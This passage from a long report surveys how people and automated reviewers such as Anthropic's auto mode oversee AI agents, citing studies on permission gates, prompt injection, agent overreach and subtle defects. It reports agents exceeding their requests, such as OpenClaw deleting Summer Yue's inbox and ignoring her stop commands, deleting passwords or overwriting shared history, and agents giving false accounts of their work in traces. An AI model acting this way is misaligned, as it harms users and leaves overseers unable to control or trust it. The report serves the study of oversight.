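In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The person who wrote the request could immediately say whether she meant that, if asked in words she understood. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

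### Tests with unclear requests

Researchers outside Anthropic have tested auto mode on this kind of uncertainty. In April 2026, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues gave 128 requests from a test collection called AmPermBench to Claude Code running on Sonnet 4.6. One request asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computer system that also contained similar jobs the user had not authorised it to cancel. Across all 128 requests, the agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something outside the user's request.

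The table compares their results with those from Anthropic. "Harmful" includes unauthorised changes.

| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026, employees' use | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, March 2026, artificial data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, August 2026, commands shown to testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
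| Ji and colleagues, April 2026, all changes | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026, changes the model reviewed | 70% of 91 | 32% of 69 |

In the last row, the model blocked 30% of the unauthorised changes it reviewed and 32% of the authorised ones, a d′ of about zero. These figures combine tasks with different results. When the agent had to cancel jobs, auto mode did much better than chance, blocking 15 of 32 unauthorised changes and only six of 57 authorised ones.

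Auto mode never sent another 51 unauthorised changes to its reviewing model. When the usual command for a task was unavailable, the agent sometimes edited a project file that listed the jobs or stored items, and auto mode does not review such edits. According to Anthropic's current documentation, most edits in the working folder are still exempt from review, although the default reviewing model is now Sonnet 5.

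Ji and colleagues chose requests that were hard to interpret, so their rates do not apply to everyday use. They also did not test whether people would do better. A user should know which jobs are hers, but to recognize one she would need to see its name and owner in the prompt.

### Tests with hidden harm and planted instructions

A reviewer can fully understand the request and still miss harm that isn't visible in the command. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. The tool damaged the file in 62.7% of the tasks under auto mode, compared with 71.6% when nobody reviewed the commands. In a broader set of 682 tasks, auto mode reduced the share that ended in harm from 19.7% to 14.8%.

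The researchers then replaced auto mode's reviewer with their own, which first runs each command in a sealed-off environment and examines what changed. The rate for the hidden-harm tasks fell to 6.9%. Auto mode had lacked the kind of evidence that many players overlooked when they approved `npm run analyze`.

These figures are better evidence about the design of auto mode than about Anthropic's product, because Wu and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model. The runs without review also used different agent software, so the first two comparisons are less exact than the third.

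Auto mode gives users little protection from requests they make themselves. *Ajar* (2026) reports that in a September 2026 test with Sonnet 5, auto mode allowed every action when the instruction was in the user's own message. This is partly intentional, since auto mode checks whether the user asked for an action. But a user can paste in a harmful prompt from someone else, as an Anthropic employee did in the company's February exercise.

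The evidence on prompt injection is mixed. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so the automated reviewer had almost nothing to catch. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found that auto mode missed 12% of a separate set of artificial attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward.

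Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation that it stopped prompt injection. Later in August, Johann Rehberger reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that each succeeded in three or four of five attempts, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. Fifteen attempts are too few to estimate a general success rate, but they show that some attacks can succeed even when none of 72 prepared attacks did.

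### Automated review for people who do not program

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. As a result, many people who have never used a command line will stop seeing most permission prompts.

Auto mode is probably an improvement for actions that require technical knowledge. Paid testers in a coding study approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, and the accountant is unlikely to do much better with commands she cannot read. But Anthropic says the data in its announcement apply specifically to Claude Code, so they don't show how often auto mode would stop an email to the wrong client. Auto mode also cannot know that a client's assistant isn't allowed to see the payroll unless it has access to that information, and nothing in its published rules suggests that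 it would notice last year's tax rate in a spreadsheet.

Users can still choose to approve actions themselves, as Anthropic recommends for sensitive files in Cowork. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also suggests considering this for tasks that involve money or messages sent in the user's name, and Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* gives the university's staff similar advice. The accountant can follow this advice because she knows which of her tasks are sensitive.

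It is unclear whether her approval would then add much. The testers' results are discouraging, but they were answering routine prompts and had no reason to expect a dangerous one. An accountant who turns on manual approval to send one payroll file has a specific worry and fewer prompts to read. She is more like the code reviewers who had received a security instruction, about half of whom found each flaw.

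Some actions still require the user's permission in every mode. In Chrome, these include entering potentially sensitive information into a website, and in Cowork they include permanently deleting files. But according to Anthropic's safety advice for Cowork, auto mode doesn't screen a connected service's tools if the user has set them to "Always allow", unless the connection marks the tool as destructive. If the accountant once gave that permission to her email program, the agent could send the payroll file without either her or the automated reviewer checking it.

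## Non-technical people supervising an assistant for a simulated day

The testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands had to work out what each command would do. An agent that runs errands mostly proposes things anyone can understand, such as buying a lounge pass or deleting a timesheet. A reviewer can recognise overreach just by comparing the proposal with what she asked for. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people outside the software industry do this.

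### How often agents overreach

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of overreach. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes some promotions. She loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions.

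Four recent models overreached in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The tasks were designed to elicit overreach, so this rate does not represent everyday use. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A reviewer who looks only for signs of an attacker would therefore miss much of the overreach.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference may arise because more careful agents ask more often. The "user" was an AI model instructed to refuse any overreach the agent proposed, and real users may be less strict.

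In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. In one test, three of the four products deleted the only copy of a live system's passwords when asked to tidy a folder. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overreached in 0.2–4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4–27.7% for the other three products. Clear instructions also helped. In one set of scenarios, Claude Code never overreached when the request spelled out what it was allowed to do, but did so 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed that passage.

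### Eighteen actions and three ways to approve them

In August 2026, Yan recruited US residents through UserTesting, a website that pays people to try out digital products. The analysis covers 113 people. Yan excluded software workers but did not select for any other profession, so the participants were members of the public rather than a sample of domain experts.

Participants supervised an imaginary assistant that sorted their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Eleven of its 18 scripted actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for these goals. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, were overreach. The description of each action was in plain language and included the relevant data, recipient or amount.

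One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that the model Claude Sonnet 5 had escalated, and saw the other eight marked as handled automatically. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Their rules then determined which actions ran, which were blocked and which they were asked to decide on. Five harmless actions outside these categories, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, ran automatically.

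| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Approve what the model escalates | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Set rules in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

People who approved every action let 94.1% of the required actions through, so they denied 5.9%. These pooled rates give

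d′ = z(59.6%) − z(5.9%) ≈ 0.24 + 1.56 ≈ 1.8

This is close to the first invented reviewer's 1.90 and well above the rough guess of 0.8 for Anthropic's testers. So people without a software background can tell requested actions from unrequested ones fairly well when they can read the action the agent proposes.

The conditions were favourable, however. Sessions took about 11 minutes, and nearly four in ten actions were overreach, so participants were often reminded that the assistant might exceed its task. Nobody was trying to deceive them either. An attacker could have described an unrequested payment as part of the trip.

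### Which actions people stopped

The next table shows how often people approved each overreach action when prompted about it. In the third group, only people whose rule was "ask" received a prompt.

| Overreach action | Approved every action | Model escalated | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
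| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The airport call has a large effect on the totals. It costs nothing and reveals little, and many travellers would be glad to have their flight confirmed. Excluding that call, people who reviewed every action blocked 68% of the overreach, and their d′ rises to about 2.0.

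All three groups were most wary of the public post. Other people would see it at once, and it could tell a burglar that the house is empty. In the first group, seven of 34 people approved it.

The other five actions are harder to interpret because 11 or 12 of the 34 people approved each one, although the consequences differ greatly. Travel insurance costs $12, a permanently deleted record cannot be recovered, and private messages contain other people's secrets. Participants may have objected to anything they had not requested, with little regard for how serious it was. Or different people may have approved each action for different reasons. With groups this small, moderate differences between the actions could also go undetected.

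Deleting the timesheet is the closest of the seven to office work. An accountant might be stricter about it than these participants because she knows how long a firm must keep timesheets.

### A model that escalated every overreach action

Claude Sonnet 5 was better than the participants at finding overreach. Before the study, it judged each action using a description of the task but not Yan's labels. It escalated all seven overreach actions, but also three of the 11 required ones: moving a promotional email to the trash, booking the airport ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Blocking every action it escalated would have prevented all the overreach but left the traveller without a ride to the airport.

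Leaving the decision to people let 96.9% of the required actions go through, but it also gave up much of the model's protection. Participants approved 142 of the 308 overreach prompts, or 46.1%. This is slightly more than the 40.3% among people who were asked to approve every action, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Seven in ten prompts in this group concerned overreach, so a prompt was a stronger sign of trouble. But participants knew only that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure about, and the prompts did not indicate when an action went beyond their request. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the first group, but were no stricter.

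The automated review was still useful because it spared each person eight prompts. People and the model together reached a d′ of about 2.0, roughly the same as people who handled every approval themselves. This result might not hold for unclear requests, which caused auto mode to miss most of the unauthorised changes in the test by Ji and colleagues.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, also found it easier to reduce the number of problems people face than to improve how people respond to them. They compared four forms of oversight with 48 people on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often when people supervised them through plans, but people did not improve as much at stopping those actions once they were visible.

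### Rules that mostly said "ask"

In the experiment, participants who set rules in advance blocked less overreach than either of the other groups, even though such rules seem to offer a way around tired or hasty approvals. A person can decide calmly that the agent must never read her private messages, and the software then enforces this even when she is busy.

Most participants decided little in advance. The 35 people each set a rule for four categories, and of these 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions produced a prompt, and participants approved 133 of these. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules stopped the other 31.

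"Ask" was a reasonable choice for three of the categories. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked both the lounge pass and the ride to the airport, while "allow" would have permitted both. Participants' actual "never" rules blocked 11 required actions. But in the private information category, "never" would have stopped two overreach actions without disrupting the trip. Only 10 people chose it, though participants could not have known that the assistant would have no good reason to read private data that day.

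Narrower questions may make people more willing to give permanent answers. In the data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues, where each request named particular data and a purpose, participants gave a permanent answer about 45% of the time, usually "always share", compared with 19% of the rules in Yan's experiment. About 85% of participants would share either everything or nothing for entertainment, but only 32–44% would do so for shopping, finance or travel. A single rule for "spending money" is therefore probably too broad for many people.

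The rule-setters blocked less of the overreach because they said yes more often when the agent asked, not because they were reluctant to commit. If they had denied prompts as often as the people asked to approve every action, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group did.

This could be partly because the most cautious people chose "never" and so received no prompts in that category, leaving more permissive people to answer. But that cannot explain the final outcome, which also counts the automatic blocks. Under the rules, 60.4% of the overreach went ahead, compared with 40.3% when people approved every action.

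Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, or they may have trusted the assistant because it followed their rule by asking. Yan's experiment did not test either explanation. Participants in the HAT-Lab study similarly took warnings as a sign of safety.

The groups may also have differed from the start. The software initially assigned people to the three designs at random, but Yan later recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was much smaller than the others. More than half of the final rules group came from this second round. The result still holds among the 94 people from the first round, where rule-setters blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval: 10 to 40 points).

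That first round has its own problem, because the rules group had only 16 members, while the other two had 34 and 44. If participants were equally likely to get each design, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 600 times. More people may have given up when they had to set rules. Those who stayed might then have been unusually agreeable, which could have affected their approvals.

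Yan preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. The results did not support the predictions that rules would save time compared with approving everything, or that rules would match people's earlier preferences better than automated review. The difference in blocked overreach between rule-setters and people who approved everything remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between rule-setters and the automated review group did not.

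A real product's software would also have to recognise which actions a rule covers. In the experiment, Yan had assigned every action to its category by hand. In a separate test, a model sorted 120 software tools into categories by reading their descriptions. A simulated "never" rule based on the model's labels failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

### Whether an approval was a mistake

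The experiment counts every approved overreach action as a failure of protection, but people may want an action they didn't request. Someone who approves a $12 travel insurance offer because they want the insurance hasn't made an error. The "miss rate" still counts that approval as one, so a d′ of 1.8 may understate how well people noticed that an action went beyond their request.

People also differ in what they welcome. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data from Wu and colleagues, notes that participants rarely agreed with one another on a request and that the same person might share her location with one app but not another.

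Participants' own earlier answers offer a better standard than the researcher's labels. Before the simulated day, everyone considered eight examples, such as an assistant deciding to read private messages to fill in details, and chose whether it should act automatically, ask first or never do it. Rule-setters later received 56 prompts about kinds of overreach they had said an assistant should never commit, and approved 24. Seventeen of the 35 people approved at least one.

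The reviewers may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the actual case. But they did so within minutes, and an approval that contradicts a reviewer's own stated wish is more likely to be a mistake than one that contradicts only the script.

At the end, participants reviewed the actions that had gone ahead and marked each as fine, unwanted or unsure. These answers could help separate extra actions people welcomed from approvals they regretted, but the paper does not report them. Participants reported feeling equally in control under all three designs, so a feeling of control does not indicate how much overreach a design stops.

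The setting probably encouraged approval. The money and messages were imaginary, and people who are paid to try a product may want to see what it can do. But the participants had few prompts to answer and little time to become tired or complacent.

Yan worked alone and without an institution, so the division into required and overreach actions rests largely on one person's judgement. The model independently escalated all seven overreach actions, which gives the division some support. The study had no formal ethics review because Yan had no access to a review board. Participants gave informed consent, and the simulation did not touch any real accounts.

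The argument that an unrequested action may be welcome is weaker at work. A traveller can accept a lounge pass because she is paying for it, but an accountant who asked for one client's figures cannot make it acceptable for the agent to read another client's payroll by clicking "allow". The accountant may be responsible for the breach even if the extra information proves useful.

### Summer Yue's inbox

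Yan's participants could rely on the software to wait for their answer, but Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, could not when she set an agent to work on her email in February 2026. The agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw, ran on a computer in her home. Goldman (2026) reported in the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that it deleted her entire inbox, although she had told it to ask for confirmation first. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

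Yue had asked for almost the same thing as the user in Zhang and colleagues' example. According to her account, which Willison quotes on his blog, she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to make room for more. The condensed version left out her instruction.

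She noticed the problem and responded correctly. Over about three minutes she told the agent to stop several times, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her as saying she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

A request to wait is part of the conversation, so it works only as long as the agent remembers and follows it. An enforced approval is a separate software check that blocks the action until the user answers. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes such a check, in which a command runs only if the program's policy and a list of permitted commands both allow it and, depending on the settings, the user approves it too. Yue's expertise in AI could not make up for the lack of an effective check. An accountant would not need to know what compaction is if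 such a check were in place.

Users cannot always tell which kind of approval they have. The Claude chatbot offers the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", which resemble Yan's rules. Michael and Roesner found that it had created an email draft under "Needs approval" without asking. The agent said it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to make it ask every time, so a user could only rule out such exceptions by blocking the tool.

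Even an enforced prompt protects an inbox only if the user answers correctly, and about a third of the people who approved every action let the assistant permanently delete a timesheet. An enforced "never" rule for deletion would have been safer for a task like Yue's. She wanted only suggestions, so the rule would not have blocked anything she wanted, and it would not have depended on her answering a prompt correctly.

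## Subtle errors in agent-written code and completed web tasks

Being able to block an action helps little when the user wants it done but the agent does it wrong. An accountant who asks for a payroll calculation has no reason to deny the agent permission to make one. If the total is wrong, she can find out only by examining the work.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch subtle errors in code. Their 36 participants had at least basic knowledge of Python. Each used a coding agent for six small tasks, such as building a waiting list or adding up charges. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, it wrote code with a "silent defect", an error that passed the automatic checks. In the other two, the code failed the checks, and a comment identified the problem.

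Participants' work had to pass a set of checks before they could hand it in. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions, so a pass did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

They readily identified the visible failures (the paper gives no exact rate) but found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

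### A refund that the code ignored

In the billing task, the program had to calculate each member's total by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds as well.

Suppose a member pays $60 and later gets a full refund. The total should be zero, but the defective code calculates $60. Rerunning the task's example might not reveal this error. Testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it either, because the code handled cancellations correctly. To find the error, a participant had to test a charge with an equal refund or read the code that handled refunds.

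| Task | Silent defect | Test that would expose it | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges back-to-back classes | One class starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | One member attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | A machine's readings are out of order | 4 of 12 |
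| Build a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | A member's earlier request appears further down | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate labels | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | The same label appears in capitals and lower case | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | A charge has an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

People need little or no knowledge of Python to think of these tests. For example, anyone who runs a gym knows that a member can attend two classes. The results varied so much between defects that the overall 39% is a poor guide to how many subtle errors people would catch in other work.

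### Where the checks fell short

Most people who missed a defect had checked something. The 43 unresolved cases break down as follows:

- in 23, participants made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code;
- in six, they relied on the automatic checks alone;
- in five, they tested for a plausible problem that was not the actual one;
- in five, they produced a result that exposed the defect but did not recognise it;
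- in four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

In about two-thirds of these cases, nobody had tested a particular requirement. Reviewers who ask the agent to check its code get no independent judgement, even if it may feel like a second opinion. They also may not know what the agent examined.

Participants resolved more silent defects after they saw, halfway through, whether their first three solutions worked. They resolved 10 of 36 (27.8%) before this feedback and 18 of 35 (51.4%) after it. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second half, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions".

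A security instruction also improved detection in the code review experiment by Braz and colleagues. However, Dissanayake and colleagues had no comparison group that continued without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement in their study.

### Programming skill

Beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Participants rated their own skill, and the groups had only six, 23 and seven people. Beginners resolved two defects out of 12, so one more would have raised their rate to 25%. The trend was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041). Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

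A larger experiment found no benefit from programming skill. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code specifying something that must be true of a program's result. Participants judged whether AI-written assertions were correct. Half of the assertions were incorrect.

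In one example, a program checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The incorrect assertion skips pairs of equal numbers, so it misses two 3s, even though the distance between them is zero. Only 18% of those who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong.

Overall, participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Counting a rejection as a denial, this gives

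d′ = z(49.0%) − z(26.1%) ≈ −0.03 + 0.64 ≈ 0.6

Yan's participants reached about 1.8 without any software background, but they had the much easier task of comparing an agent's action with a request.

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, knowledge of Python or use of AI models predicted accuracy. Their participants judged short pieces of code in an online survey, whereas those in the silent-defect experiment could run the program and repair it. Skill may matter more when people can use it to investigate the code. The silent-defect experiment was also smaller and may have exaggerated the effect of skill by chance.

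### Confidence after a missed error

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to resolve a silent defect. In the first half, their average confidence was 4.30 for defects they resolved and 4.12 for those they did not. Learning their results did not significantly improve how well their confidence matched their performance. Kaufman and colleagues also found that average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether people judged an assertion correctly or incorrectly.

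Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they resolved. Across all participants, tasks with a resolved defect took 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes for the rest. Finding a defect may explain part of both differences, because fixing it takes time and makes a person feel thorough.

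An employer could therefore learn more by asking "What did you test?" than "Are you sure?"

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user described finding that the AI had cited an article that did not exist. The user said the discovery "snapped me out of it". The experiment offers some evidence that this alertness fades quickly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved it in one of 11 (9.1%).

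The 9.1% comes from only six people. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in the same half resolved 39%, so the failure may not have helped much even at first. The paper's overall rate of 40% after a visible failure implies 14 resolved defects, but the two groups add up to 13. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive rather than conclusive.

Subtle errors don't startle people the way obvious ones do, and people may never learn to distrust an agent that makes them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer, and others always argued for the wrong one.

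When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Real assistants are wrong only some of the time, which probably makes their errors harder to learn from.

### The price of an aquarium ticket

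Completed web tasks raise the same problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that can browse the web. The agent's trace shows the plan, each action and screenshots of the pages it visited. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

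In the opening study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, if they went four times a year. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two.

The agent had to find the ticket prices, add them up for four visits and subtract the cost of the passes. In six of 12 attempts it could not find the youth price, so it estimated one and carried on. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. If the estimate for one child's ticket is $5 too high, the saving is $20 too high, but the final figure does not look odd.

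Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The agent made other choices that affected the result. For example, it assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, and only two people noticed this. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

The trace can also be wrong. A participant ordering pizza with side dishes believed the agent's log entry that it had added three items to the basket, when the basket contained only two.

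### A quicker search and more misplaced confidence

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays. One showed the agent's steps as a flowchart, another gave a written summary with links to screenshots, and the third listed the task's requirements and the assumptions behind the answer.

Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the list, which also took the longest to review. Each display came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

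For the final study, the researchers combined the list with the full trace. They marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
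| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts in the table are reconstructed from the paper's averages. They show that participants caught no more errors with the new interface. The small gain in accuracy came from participants accepting two more correct answers.

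Participants caught wrong answers about 40 seconds faster, but were more confident in the wrong answers they missed. Both effects are uncertain because there were so few participants. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the increase in confidence barely excludes it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green tick beside each completed requirement may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. The researchers added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the trace wrongly showed that the agent had met it. This made the agent's mistake easier to read and apparently more believable.

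### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and thought they might have followed a similar one.

The agent's method for the aquarium task was reasonable, but one number was wrong. A short description of the method could read the same whether the agent had found that number or guessed it.

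A sensible method is good evidence for an answer only if wrong answers usually come from worse methods. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its answers wrong, and its method looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. (These numbers are invented.) Once a reviewer has seen a sensible method, the chance of an error is still

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

She has learned almost nothing from reading the method, though it may have reassured her a great deal. Trusting work because its method sounds right is more reasonable with a human colleague, since people who can explain a sound method have often followed it. Some of the experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of its work. One of them, who had released software in a programming language they had not known a month earlier,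 said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

Checking the easy parts can further reassure reviewers. In the final Microsoft study, participants often confirmed the arithmetic or compared the text with a screenshot, then missed an error elsewhere. A trace also draws attention to what the agent did, so reviewers can easily overlook a page it never opened.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how explanations affect people who cannot easily check an answer themselves. High school graduates judged AI answers to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. Each condition had 25 people, who earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

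| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the model's reasoning made people accept more right answers but did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. When participants found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. These figures only partly support the paper's conclusion that reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are right.

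Reviewers wrongly accepted answers least often when they saw arguments for and against the answer. This is promising, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a drop of seven points could easily be chance.

An explanation can also lead people to rely less on their own knowledge. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only its answer, and about 81% when they also saw its reasoning. The effect is small, but it matters because a domain expert's main contribution as a reviewer is the knowledge that the agent lacks.

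### Checking a result without reading the code

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied ten professionals, mostly in marketing and sales, who knew their field but not programming. They reviewed eight analyses of a fictional television company's sales. They saw plain-language explanations of the methods and results, but not the code. Each task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best reviewers received a bonus.

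In one task, the AI had to calculate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. Most didn't notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks omitted holidays, although seasonal demand is basic knowledge in marketing. In general, they were better at criticising what an explanation contained than at noticing what it left out.

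When the researchers divided the explanations into clear steps, eight of nine people in a second survey noticed the problem with the price. The new layout made no substantial difference to how often people noticed the other flaws. The groups were tiny and the model dates from 2024, but the study shows that suspicion and professional knowledge are not always enough to catch errors. The participants had trouble applying what they knew to an unfamiliar technical method.

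They also could not run the analysis on an example of their own. Scientists who program can do this. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' descriptions of a task for which they had used AI to help with code. Just over half (52.8%) mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. The descriptions were short, so some respondents may have left out checks they made.

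Scientists often do not know what the right result should look like, which limits what they can learn by running the code. Their confidence in their own checking was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool and in their ability to do the task alone than to the checking methods they reported, which were not reliably related to it. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves.

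The accountant can check the agent's payroll program more easily when she already knows the answer to a case. She can run the program on a copy of last month's data and compare the result with figures she has checked by hand. To catch less obvious mistakes, she should include awkward cases, such as an employee who left halfway through the month or returned an overpayment, which she can choose without knowing Python. An ordinary month with no repayments could pass the test even if the program ignores repayments.

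For a web task, she can look up the most important figures at their source. For example, visiting the aquarium's price page is a better way to check the youth ticket than rereading the agent's plan. This takes much less time than repeating the whole task.

Checking that a result is correct doesn't show everything the code did. A program that calculates every salary correctly could also send the payroll data to a stranger, and an accountant can't discover that by checking the totals.

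## Physicians, lawyers and analysts checking AI work in their own field

Doctors can find mistakes in a diagnosis, and lawyers in a brief, without reading any code. Domain experts should therefore have their largest advantage over other reviewers when an AI system works in their own field. Experiments confirm that doctors have an advantage, but doctors also let through many errors they should have been able to catch. Some lawyers have filed documents with errors that anyone could have found in minutes.

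### Doctors and laypeople given the same advice

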